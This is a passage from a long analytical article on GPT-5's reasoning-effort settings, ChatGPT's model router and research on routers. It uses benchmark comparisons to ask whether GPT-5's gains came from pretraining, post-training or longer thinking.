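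Twenty of the 24 points came from the step between minimal and low effort, and the other four came between low and high. If ChatGPT behaved anything like the sweep, a subscriber whose question reached the reasoning model but received less thinking than someone else's would usually have lost little. A subscriber whose question the router never sent to a reasoning model could have lost far more.

The averages hide some variation. On the long-document test, which requires reasoning across about 100,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 ranked first at high effort and second at medium effort. OpenAI had told developers that extra effort barely helped with finding a single passage in a long document. The amount of reasoning needed for a text of a given length evidently depends on the question.

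OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking did better than o3 while writing 50–80% fewer tokens. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-5 at high effort scored 68 but used 64% more tokens than o3, which used 50 million. Both can be right, since OpenAI's claim was about particular abilities, such as visual reasoning and coding with tools, and could refer to lower effort settings.

Artificial Analysis called GPT-5's top score a new high, but judged the increase over o3 not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 or from GPT-4o to o1. Someone who already used o3 for everything could see even GPT-5's best result as a modest step.

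### How effort changes a ranking

Later tables put reasoning and fast models on one scale, which makes the effect on rankings easy to see. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, October 2026) lists index scores for about a hundred models, mostly taken from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis had changed its index by then, and GPT-5 at high effort scored 35 on the version used in the paper, instead of 68. A few of the paper's scores are converted from another version of the index.

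| Model | Setting | Index score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High effort | 35 | Direct |
| Qwen3.5 35B | With reasoning | 30.5 | Converted |
| GPT-5 mini | High effort | 26 | Direct |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Without reasoning | 23.6 | Converted |
| GPT-4.1 | No reasoning | 20 | Direct |
| GPT-5 nano | High effort | 20 | Direct |
| GPT-5 | Minimal effort | 16.7 | Converted |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | No reasoning | 11 | Direct |

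The score for GPT-5 at minimal effort is the least certain. Wang and colleagues needed it only as a stand-in for a version of GPT-5 built for web search. Artificial Analysis had scored minimal effort at 11 on the other version, so they converted it with a straight line fitted to 26 models that appear on both:

score = −2.21 + 1.72 × 11 = 16.7

The 11 is a rounded number, and anything from 10.5 to 11.5 would give a result between 15.9 and 17.6. The line also won't fit every model exactly. To test how much inexact scores affected their results, Wang and colleagues randomly shifted each score by up to five points. The same margin here would put GPT-5 at minimal effort anywhere from 11.7 to 21.7. It was probably better than GPT-4o. The table suggests it was worse than GPT-4.1, but the difference is too small to be sure, and the 2025 sweep put the two at about the same level.

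Two reversals in the table are more reliable. GPT-5 mini at high effort scores 26, which is above the full GPT-5 at minimal effort even allowing for a five-point error in the full model's favour. Qwen3.5 35B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beats GPT-5 when neither does much reasoning and loses when both do. Qwen's lead with little reasoning doesn't depend on the conversion, because it was also ahead on the original version, by 15 to 11. Which of these models is better therefore depends on their reasoning settings.

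Newer OpenAI models show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of its family, scores 40 at extra-high effort, while the larger GPT-5.4 mini scores about 31 at medium.

When a ranking gives only a model's name, readers have to guess the reasoning effort, and sometimes researchers do too. Wang and colleagues ran some models without choosing an effort, then inferred the provider's setting from the length of the answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 1,323 tokens with no setting and 1,311 at medium, so they gave it the medium score. They had no such evidence for GPT-5 and used its high-effort score, although OpenAI's default for developers was medium. The two settings scored only one point apart in the 2025 sweep, so the assumption probably made little difference.

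### METR's estimate for GPT-5

Some of the best evidence that progress had not slowed after GPT-4 came from METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model several times on each of its software tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β were 1 and the horizon two hours, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

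According to OpenAI, METR's launch figure for GPT-5, 2 hours and 17 minutes, was for the reasoning model. OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours but does not state the effort level. METR also refers to its "GPT-5-Thinking evaluation" in a later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5 worked inside software that let it use tools over many steps. Like OpenAI's high-effort scores, the figure therefore measures what GPT-5 could do in good conditions, and it does not measure ChatGPT's fast model.

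According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of about two hours therefore does not mean that it had an even chance on every two-hour task. METR had also found at least seven tasks that the model never solved, and judged that those failures reflected real limits, not faults in the test.

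METR has since revised the estimate upwards. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170, with 31 that take people eight hours or more instead of 14. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with an interval from 117 to 480, and o3's rose from 94 to 121. The new tasks added 76 minutes to the same model's estimate, more than the 44 minutes that had separated GPT-5 from o3 at launch.

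The 214-minute estimate is probably a little high. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, a penalty that had made the curves too shallow and led to overestimates for the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the reduction for recent models at up to 20%, which would leave GPT-5 between about 171 and 214 minutes. The paper also found that the choice of tasks causes more error than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

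Newer models have much longer time horizons than GPT-5, whichever of its figures is right and even allowing for its wide interval. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours. But METR gives each model one figure, so its results can't show how much of the growth depends on longer thinking.

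### A sweep of a 2026 model

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, show little sign that the gap between effort settings has narrowed. It should have narrowed if developers had learned to build most of the benefit of reasoning into quick answers. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* compares 22 configurations by their scores on the Artificial Analysis index and their estimated cost per test task.

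| Reasoning effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | $0.18 |
| Medium | 56 | $0.29 |
| High | 57 | $0.43 |
| Extra high | 59 | $0.63 |
| Max | 61 | $0.95 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored six points higher at high effort than at low, compared with a four-point gap for GPT-5. The two sweeps used different versions of the index, so they don't prove that the gap grew, but it hasn't closed. GPT-5.6 Sol also has two settings above high, which together add another four points. From low to max, its score rises by a fifth and its cost rises more than fivefold.

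The model's rank still depends on its settings. Wang and colleagues list the same scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at high and extra-high effort, which suggests that the two sets of figures are on the same scale. On their list, a score of 51 ties with the older GPT-5.5 at medium effort and is below Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap Google model at 56. A score of 61 would tie with Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, both at high effort, near the top.

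Dubach's sweep starts at low effort, so it omits the step that mattered most for GPT-5, from almost no reasoning to a little. The only 2026 model in Wang and colleagues' list that provides evidence on that step is Qwen3.5 35B, which scores 23.6 without reasoning and 30.5 with it. That is a gain of about 30%, whereas GPT-5's score roughly doubled between minimal and high effort. The gap may have narrowed at the bottom of the scale while persisting higher up, but this is one small model from a different company, and Alibaba may have trained it better to answer immediately.

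More effort can also fail to help in ways that an index doesn't capture. Dubach used Codex Ultra, a setting that divides a coding job among several agents working in parallel, and found that the agents sometimes expanded the plan and checked one another's work without finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol could get stuck without Ultra too, inspecting a problem and repeatedly revising its plan while Dubach waited for the change he had asked for. He thought medium effort was clearly the best value.

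### From benchmark scores to ChatGPT answers

The 44 points for minimal effort in the 2025 sweep are a score for the reasoning model. A separate fast model answered most ChatGPT messages, so the score doesn't describe ChatGPT's default mode. It would overstate what most ChatGPT users received on equations like 5.9 = x + 5.11, which the reasoning model at minimal effort nearly always solved and the fast model usually got wrong. It could understate the quality of conversation, since OpenAI designed the fast model for chat.

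The choice of questions also favours reasoning. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the setting, add nothing to the gap between settings. Test designers tend to remove questions that every model can answer, because those no longer distinguish between models. Most of the eight tests in the 2025 index have answers that a model can work towards step by step, such as a number, a working program or the right option on a science exam.

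Many ChatGPT requests may benefit less from reasoning. Thinking for longer may not improve a birthday message, and it can't supply a fact that the model never learned, which is why SimpleQA scores differ much less between the fast model and the reasoning model than AIME scores do. For a user with mostly simple requests, the 24-point gap overstates how much the router could reduce the quality of answers. It may be about right for someone who asked ChatGPT to check a contract or repair a program, and that person had more reason to write a review.

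## Experiments on whether routers choose well

The router controlled how much of the difference between the fast model and the reasoning model each ChatGPT user saw. OpenAI published no test of how well the router chose between them. Researchers have tested many other routers, and the commercial ones have mostly done no better than picking a model at random.

### Predicting whether thinking will help

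A router chooses before either model has written anything, so it has to predict from the message and the conversation so far whether thinking would change the answer. Thinking helps only on questions that are too hard for the fast model but not for the reasoning model, so judging difficulty isn't quite enough. These questions may be hard to recognize from their wording. For example, 5.9 = x + 5.11 looks like school homework, but the fast model usually got it wrong.

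Sometimes very few questions benefit from more reasoning. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* compares the Instant and Thinking modes of GPT-5.2 on questions from a British exam for doctors. Instant was right in 549 of 579 responses and Thinking in 563. A router that sent these questions to Thinking at random would have gained one correct answer for about every 41 questions sent. Thinking helped most on questions about medical investigations, raising the score from 42 to 47 out of 51, and did slightly worse than Instant on questions about the causes of disease.

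Thinking matters far more on other kinds of questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA and by 50.3% on FRAMES, whose questions require several linked steps. The baseline was the reasoning model at minimal effort, which declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions. A router may classify both exam questions and FRAMES questions as requests for facts.

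### Missed and needless escalations

A router can make two kinds of error. A missed escalation leaves a question with the fast model when the reasoning model would have given a better answer. A needless escalation sends a question to the reasoning model when the fast model would have done as well.

When the router misses an escalation, the user gets a worse answer, often without knowing that a better one was available. The company suffers later if the user loses confidence in the product. A needless escalation immediately adds to the company's computing bill and makes the user wait. Computing bills and impatient users are easier to measure than missed escalations, so a company that corrects the errors it can see would tend to escalate too little, even if nobody there set out to save money.

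Wang and colleagues describe a common rule for weighing accuracy against cost. For each model, the router predicts the chance of a correct answer, q, and the cost of producing it, c. It then picks the model with the highest value of

q − λc

where λ is the weight that the operator gives to cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a router expects the fast model to be right 70% of the time at a cost of 1, and the reasoning model 90% of the time at a cost of 30. If λ is 0.005, the values are 0.695 and 0.75, and the router escalates. If λ is 0.01, they are 0.69 and 0.60, and the same question goes to the fast model. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its router used such a rule. If it did, lowering λ would have been one way to make the change to the decision boundary that Altman announced on 8 August.

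### What a user can tell from the answers

Take a set of hard questions. Let T be the share that ChatGPT gets right with thinking, F the share it gets right without, and r the share that the router escalates. If the router's choices have nothing to do with which questions thinking helps, ChatGPT's score S is

S = rT + (1 − r)F

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | T | F | r | S |
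|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoning model, half the questions escalated | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weaker reasoning model, every question escalated | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Better fast model, nothing escalated | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strong reasoning model, nothing escalated | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last row shows what would have happened during the launch-day outage if ChatGPT had sent every message to the fast model. A user sees only S, so someone who scores ChatGPT at 0.6 can't tell whether the reasoning model is weak or is strong but the router isn't using it.

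To find out, the user has to measure the models separately. From 12 August, subscribers could do this by putting the same questions to Fast, Thinking and Auto and calculating r = (S − F) / (T − F). Free users had no menu for choosing between them. The numbers in the first row give 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, but a reliable estimate would take dozens of questions.

A router that chooses well can beat the formula. If T is still 0.8 and F is still 0.4, and thinking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, then 40% of the questions are answered correctly either way, 40% only with thinking, and 20% not at all. A perfect router would escalate only the 40% that need thinking and score 0.8, while a router that escalated 40% at random would score 0.56. A fair test therefore compares a router with a random choice that uses the same amount of compute.

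### The GPT-5 entry in RouterArena

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve routers on 8,400 questions. They graded each question's difficulty by how many of 42 models answered it correctly, and classed it as hard if four or fewer did. They included GPT-5 because OpenAI had described it as containing a router.

| Entry | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Cost per 1,000 questions |
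|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 27.5% | $14.02 |
| Azure Model Router | 68.1% | 93.3% | 59.5% | 17.9% | $0.54 |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | 95.9% | 56.8% | 7.1% | $0.15 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate entry but came fifth on a score that combined accuracy with cost. It came last when Lu and colleagues weighted cost and accuracy equally.

The GPT-5 entry is almost certainly not a test of ChatGPT's router. The list of 42 models includes plain gpt-5 with the same score, 74.04%, and OpenAI's API had no router. GPT-5 cost six times as much on hard questions as on easy ones, but a reasoning model can write longer chains of thought for harder questions without a router.

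The entry is more useful for showing how much unnecessary reasoning costs. On easy questions, MIRT-BERT, a research router that chose among older and cheaper models, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and cost $0.10 per thousand questions, compared with $5.68 for GPT-5.

Microsoft's Azure Model Router is the publicly available router most similar to ChatGPT's, since at the time it chose only among OpenAI models, including the GPT-5 family. It cost 96% less than GPT-5 and scored six points lower overall. On hard questions, it gave about a third fewer correct answers than GPT-5.

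Lu and colleagues also rewrote 420 questions with heavy paraphrasing, unusual synonyms and typos. The commercial routers and several academic ones often picked a different model for the rewritten question. The rewriting was deliberately extreme, so ordinary rewording would probably change the choice less often.

### Commercial routers against a random choice

In August 2026 Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions covering coding, mathematics, general knowledge, office work and other tasks. They ran whichever model each router picked and compared the results with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, in proportions that made the cost equal.

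Every router did worse than the random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. Only the smallest gap, for the vLLM Semantic Router, was within the margin of error, and Wang and colleagues had fitted that router to their own training questions. Some of the loss came from routers having many poor-value models to choose from. But the routers still did not win when the random choice was limited to the models each router had.

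The routers also responded weakly to difficulty. Wang and colleagues checked whether routers sent the harder of two questions to the stronger model. The best router did so in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Many routers seemed to respond to the type of question instead, sending most questions of one type to the same model. If the mathematics questions in its training data were hard, such a router would send even a trivial sum to an expensive model.

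The usual objective gives routers little reason to do better. Wang and colleagues model the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d as σ(θ − d), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The gain from escalating is then

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

with θ₁ for the stronger model and θ₂ for the weaker. If the abilities are 2 and 0, the gain is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1 and only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both models usually fail. A router that maximises correct answers for a given budget should therefore leave the hardest questions to the weaker model. In the experiment, escalating the second-hardest fifth of questions beat escalating the hardest fifth by 6.3 points.

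Wang and colleagues argue that users would still want the stronger model to attempt the hardest questions. That is a judgment about preferences, but it fits what happened in August 2025, when people posted GPT-5's failures on problems meant to test its limits. If OpenAI trained its router on a similar objective, the router would have sent some of those problems to the fast model because they were so hard.

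The researchers then built their own router, which predicted difficulty from the internal activity of a small model as it read the question. It correctly ordered about 80% of pairs of questions by difficulty on types it had trained on, and about 56% on new types. Ten times as much training data within a type did not improve its predictions for unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues infer that difficulty can be predicted only to a limited extent from the question itself.

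Wang and colleagues' router only matched random choice on accuracy, partly because the two models they used had similar scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.6 points below Opus 5 at 4% of the cost, so even perfect choices would have gained little. OpenAI's models were much further apart in August 2025, when thinking added more than 20 points on competition mathematics. Bad choices reduced accuracy more then, but good choices weren't necessarily easier to make. When Wang and colleagues replaced Gemini with the much weaker gpt-oss-20b, the router did worse than random at every budget on the usual measure, because the hardest questions tended to have the longest and most expensive answers.

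### Turning thinking on and off within one model

ChatGPT's router chose between a model that thinks and one that mostly doesn't. Researchers can study a similar choice within a single model whose thinking can be turned on or off. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) tested six such models on five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. In the basic routing method, the model judged a problem's difficulty in a short call without thinking, chose a mode, and then solved the problem in that mode. One baseline was to always think, and the other was to never think, or to think as little as the model allowed.

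The table gives average accuracy for the four largest models. The last column, calculated from the other results, is the accuracy a random mix of the two baselines would reach using as many tokens as the router.

| Model | Always think | Never think | Router | Tokens saved against always thinking | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4% | 24.5% | 29.2% | 54% | 29.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% | 27.0% | 39.2% | 45% | 39.6% |
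| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4% | 63.7% | 68.9% | 16% | 66.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9% | 72.3% | 77.8% | 17% | 73.5% |

Ning and colleagues conclude that routing preserves accuracy while saving some tokens. That holds for the two largest models, where the router beat both baselines. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and on Seed-OSS-36B, it scored 7 and 12 points lower than always thinking, and about the same as a random mix. The router did worst on these two models, where choosing well mattered most because thinking made the most difference.

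The two smallest models did better when they never used thinking than when they always did. For one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, the average Ning and colleagues report for each method is ten points below the mean of its five scores, so the differences between methods are safer to rely on than the averages themselves.

Another method in the same benchmark replaces the separate routing step with a prompt that tells the model to match its thinking to the problem, and the model decides how much to think as it works. On Kimi-K2.5 this scored 80.8% with the same number of tokens as the router. On gpt-oss-20B it scored 32.9% with fewer than half the router's tokens. A model that has started on a problem has information that a router lacks. OpenAI moved partly in this direction with the fast model in GPT-5.1.

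Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to choose how long to reason. The model had to begin each response with NoThink, Short or Long, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for brevity in the two shorter modes. On 500 competition mathematics problems it scored 78.2%, against 79.6% for the original model, and used 41% fewer tokens. The saving was 76% on primary-school word problems and 12% on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used one mode. Reaching the same accuracy with fixed modes would have taken 27% more tokens, so choosing a mode for each problem did help.

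An earlier version of the experiment failed. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Within 30 to 50 training steps, the model was using one mode for every puzzle. Correct solutions were short, and extra tokens did not help the model solve the puzzles it failed. T and F were therefore nearly equal, so changing the share of puzzles escalated did not affect the score, and the model had no signal to learn from.

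### Choosing effort at each step

An agent could vary its reasoning effort from step to step during a long task. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small router to set the effort of gpt-oss-20b before every step. For training examples, they replayed each step of a successful run three times each at low, medium and high effort, and normally labelled the step with the lowest effort that produced the right action every time. The labels recorded whether less thinking would have been enough, which a company can rarely observe from its users' behaviour.

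The table shows results on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop.

| How the effort was chosen | Tasks completed | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARES, with further reinforcement learning | 58.5% | 476,000 |
| ARES, first version | 54.8% | 652,000 |
| Always high | 54.8% | 1,007,000 |
| Always medium | 47.3% | 137,000 |
| At random | 43.5% | 359,000 |
| By GPT-5, from a prompt | 40.0% | 132,000 |
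| Always low | 35.0% | 25,000 |

Yang and colleagues found that the trained router could match or beat constant high effort with about half the reasoning tokens. When GPT-5 chose the effort without special training, it did worse than constant medium effort and used almost the same number of tokens. General intelligence evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of how much thinking another model needs.

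The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On airline tasks, the improved ARES completed 42%, the same as constant medium effort, which used fewer tokens. That test had only about 50 tasks, so each counted for about two percentage points. On a web research test, the first version of ARES scored 41.3%, slightly below the 42.7% for constant high effort, but used 42% fewer tokens.

### What carries over to ChatGPT

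None of these studies examined the router that ran in ChatGPT. OpenAI had far more data than any of the researchers, and its router had signals that a single benchmark question doesn't provide, such as the conversation so far and users' habit of switching models. It also had only two main models to choose between, which avoids the problem the commercial routers had with long lists of models.

A short question may not show whether it needs thinking, and more data would not change that. Even when nothing was broken, ChatGPT's router therefore probably failed to send the reasoning model some questions that it would have got right. How many is unknown, because the studies disagree too much to supply a figure and benchmark questions don't resemble ordinary messages.

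When the router failed to switch to a reasoning model, the reply probably involved almost no reasoning. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports how often 17 chatbots reasoned before replying. ChatGPT's default model did so in 3 of 2,048 replies, while four other recent OpenAI models did so every time. The researchers apparently reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so ChatGPT's router played no part. The default model tested was also newer than the one from August 2025.

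Routing could also explain why GPT-5 seemed inconsistent. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose laboratory studies routing, suggested to Goldman that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, and that contradictions appeared when the system joined their answers. He said he couldn't confirm this, and OpenAI's description, in which the router picks one model for each message, does not support it. The experiments support his broader point, that making routing work is "very nontrivial", much better.

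Answers can also vary without a router. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots to name 196 structures on X-rays, then repeated the test two weeks later. They measured consistency with weighted kappa, on which 1 means identical results and 0 means no more agreement than chance. ChatGPT-5 Plus scored 0.70 in normal mode and 0.54 in thinking mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and SuperGrok 4 scored above 0.94 in both. If a router switching between models were the main cause of the inconsistency, ChatGPT should have been more consistent in thinking mode. The evidence is weak because Sivri and colleagues describe the modes as prompting strategies, so the router may have been involved in both.

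Asking for more thinking did seem to make ChatGPT more predictable. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count the entries in an unnumbered list of references. In a new conversation, the model thought for about 400 seconds and counted correctly. The guide recommends telling the model to "think hard" instead of letting it decide, because the results were more consistent. In the formula, this amounts to the user manually setting r to 1.

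## Separating gains from pretraining and gains from inference-time compute

Typing "think hard" into ChatGPT made GPT-5 think longer without changing its training. But GPT-5 was also trained differently from earlier models, so if it answered better than they did, the cause could be the longer thinking, the training or both. Critics such as Newport were mainly making a claim about pretraining, and testing it requires separating pretraining gains from other gains.

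### Three sources of improvement

Pretraining and reinforcement learning change a model's weights, while inference-time compute lets the model do more work before it answers, without changing its weights.

To isolate the gain from pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference-time compute, a tester has to hold the other two fixed. An effort sweep does this for inference-time compute. Isolating reinforcement learning would require testing one pretrained model before and after that training, with answers of the same length, and OpenAI published no such test of GPT-5. For pretraining, the cleanest comparison is between base models, which have had no post-training.

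| Comparison | Pretraining | Post-training | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at minimal and high effort | Same | Same | Different |
| GPT-4o and o3 | About equal on one measure | Different | Different |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | Different | Somewhat different | Little in either |
| GPT-4o and gpt-5-main | Unknown | Different | Little in either |
| o3 and gpt-5-thinking | Unknown | Different | Different |
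| Any two base models | Different | None | None |

Even complete data would not always give one answer, because the sources of improvement depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 30 on a test when it answers briefly and 40 when it thinks for longer. After reinforcement learning, it scores 45 and 80. Thinking time accounts for 10 of the 50 points gained if it is added first and 35 if it is added after reinforcement learning, and both splits are valid. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use its thinking time, so the two together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

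### The SimpleQA comparison

OpenAI gave accuracy figures on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for two generations of both kinds of model.

| | Fast model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | GPT-4o, 0.44 | o3, 0.54 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-main, 0.46 | gpt-5-thinking, 0.55 | +0.09 |
| Difference | +0.02 | +0.01 | |

The new generation added one or two points, while the reasoning models scored nine or ten points above the fast ones. A user who moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking therefore gained 11 points almost entirely by gaining a reasoning model, and a user who moved from o3 to gpt-5-main lost 8 points by giving one up.

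The router put most people somewhere in between. If it escalated a share r of these questions regardless of which ones needed it, ChatGPT's accuracy would be 0.46 + 0.09r. The router would have had to escalate about 89% of them to match o3's 0.54. A subscriber who had used o3 for every factual question would therefore almost certainly have found the default mode worse, despite any improvements OpenAI had made to the models.

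### A benchmark with larger gains

HealthBench Hard is a set of difficult health conversations graded against criteria that doctors wrote. Reasoning models have a much larger advantage on it than on SimpleQA. The figures, in percent, are also from OpenAI's system card.

| | Fast model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | GPT-4o, 0.0 | o3, 31.6 | +31.6 |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-main, 25.5 | gpt-5-thinking, 46.2 | +20.7 |
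| Difference | +25.5 | +14.6 | |

Moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking raises the score by 46.2 points, and moving from o3 to gpt-5-main lowers it by 6.1. The router would have had to send only about 30% of these questions to gpt-5-thinking to match o3, because gpt-5-main was already close.

Unlike on SimpleQA, the new generation did much better on HealthBench. The fast model gained 25.5 points without extended reasoning, so longer thinking can't explain the gain. It is less clear which part of the training produced it. GPT-4o scored zero, but its true score may have been negative because HealthBench deducts points for bad content. In that case, the true gap was larger.

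GPT-5's mini reasoning model scored 40.3% on HealthBench Hard, well above the full-size o3, but only 22% on SimpleQA, less than half of o3's score. Evidently, a model didn't need to be large to answer health questions well, but it did to remember obscure facts. OpenAI listed health as one of three uses it had focused on, so the health gain most likely came from post-training.

This fits the account in Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. On that account, SimpleQA without web search comes closer than the other test to measuring pretraining, and scores on it barely changed between generations.

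### What the error rates add

An accuracy score counts a wrong answer the same as "I don't know." OpenAI also reported how often each model answered SimpleQA questions wrongly: 52% for GPT-4o, 47% for gpt-5-main, 46% for o3 and 40% for gpt-5-thinking. The new generation cut this rate by five or six percentage points, nearly as much as reasoning did.

The accuracy and error figures add up to 100% for o3 but only 95% for gpt-5-thinking, and the remaining 5% appears to be questions the model declined to answer. If so, for every hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking gave six fewer wrong answers than o3 but only one more right answer, and it declined to answer the other five. OpenAI had rewarded it in training for admitting when it could not complete a task, which may have carried over to facts it didn't know. This is an improvement for users, but it comes from post-training, and a chart of accuracy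 would miss most of it.

The improvement was much larger on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations when the models could search the web. The share of answers with at least one major factual error was 44% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Search alone doesn't account for this, because on a separate set of open-ended factual questions, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 whether or not it could browse.

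Someone comparing like with like could therefore report that GPT-5 had hardly changed, based on SimpleQA accuracy, or that it had removed most serious errors, based on ChatGPT conversations. The percentage cuts in errors also start from different baselines, so they can't show whether a subscriber moved from o3 to gpt-5-main saw more or fewer errors.

### Why these comparisons do not isolate pretraining

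In each row of either table, the fast model and the reasoning model differ in training as well as thinking time, so the nine-point gap on SimpleQA includes any effect of gpt-5-thinking's reinforcement learning. The models in each column come from different generations, which may differ in pretraining, post-training or both.

OpenAI did not disclose the base models or the compute behind any of the GPT-5 models. In the system card, it described the training data only in general terms and did not say whether the fast model and the reasoning model share a base model. If they don't, part of the performance gap between them comes from pretraining.

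SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, believes that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on base models from the GPT-4o era, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. OpenAI has never confirmed this. If it is true, pretraining contributed almost nothing to the difference between the generations, and the fast model's 25.5-point gain on HealthBench Hard reflects better post-training of an old base.

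### Fewer tokens than o3

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking beat o3 while using 50–80% fewer output tokens. If so, better training must have more than made up for the reduced thinking time. This is evidence that Ord's argument, that recent gains came mostly from longer chains of thought, does not apply to the step from o3 to GPT-5. His argument is stronger for the earlier step from GPT-4o to o3, when the chains first became long.

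The saving did not appear in Artificial Analysis's tests, where GPT-5 at high effort used more tokens than o3. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a larger model uses more compute per token. If GPT-5 needed twice as much per token as o3, a 50% cut in tokens would have saved no compute, though an 80% cut would still have saved 60%. OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

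### GPT-4.5 and the compute behind GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a direct test of larger pretraining. It had no long chain of thought, so any improvement over GPT-4 came from training. Epoch AI estimates that the final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, a wide range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several.

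*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares GPT-4.5's performance with what would be expected from ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. It bases that expectation on the Llama 3 family, eight text models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Because the models came out so close together, the differences between them should mostly reflect pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 falls on or slightly above the trend extrapolated from them. Meta may have improved its post-training during those months, which would make the trend less reliable, and the extrapolation extends beyond the largest Llama model. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4.5 was about as good as expected for its size.

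GPT-4.5 was still a disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and considered this "a big disaster". Both accounts can be true, with ten times the compute producing the expected improvement and Anthropic getting more from better post-training.

GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. The notes list its price at $150 per million output tokens, against $15 for GPT-4o. A reasoning answer of 3,100 tokens would therefore cost about 5 cents at GPT-4o's price and 47 cents at GPT-4.5's. These prices are not the company's own costs, but the gap helps explain why a company would rather teach a smaller model to reason. Larger pretraining shares the drawback Ord saw in longer chains of thought, since every token from a larger model costs more.

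Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used reasoning methods to reduce the pretraining GPT-5 needed. Its illustration starts with GPT-4.5, at about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let a developer match that performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, or $20 million, plus the same $2 million for post-training. It calls the tenfold saving a rough figure that varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are not estimates of what GPT-5 cost.

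The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final run was cheaper. And if OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, it is unclear whether the larger model's compute should count towards GPT-5's total.

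### OpenAI's figures for pretraining alone

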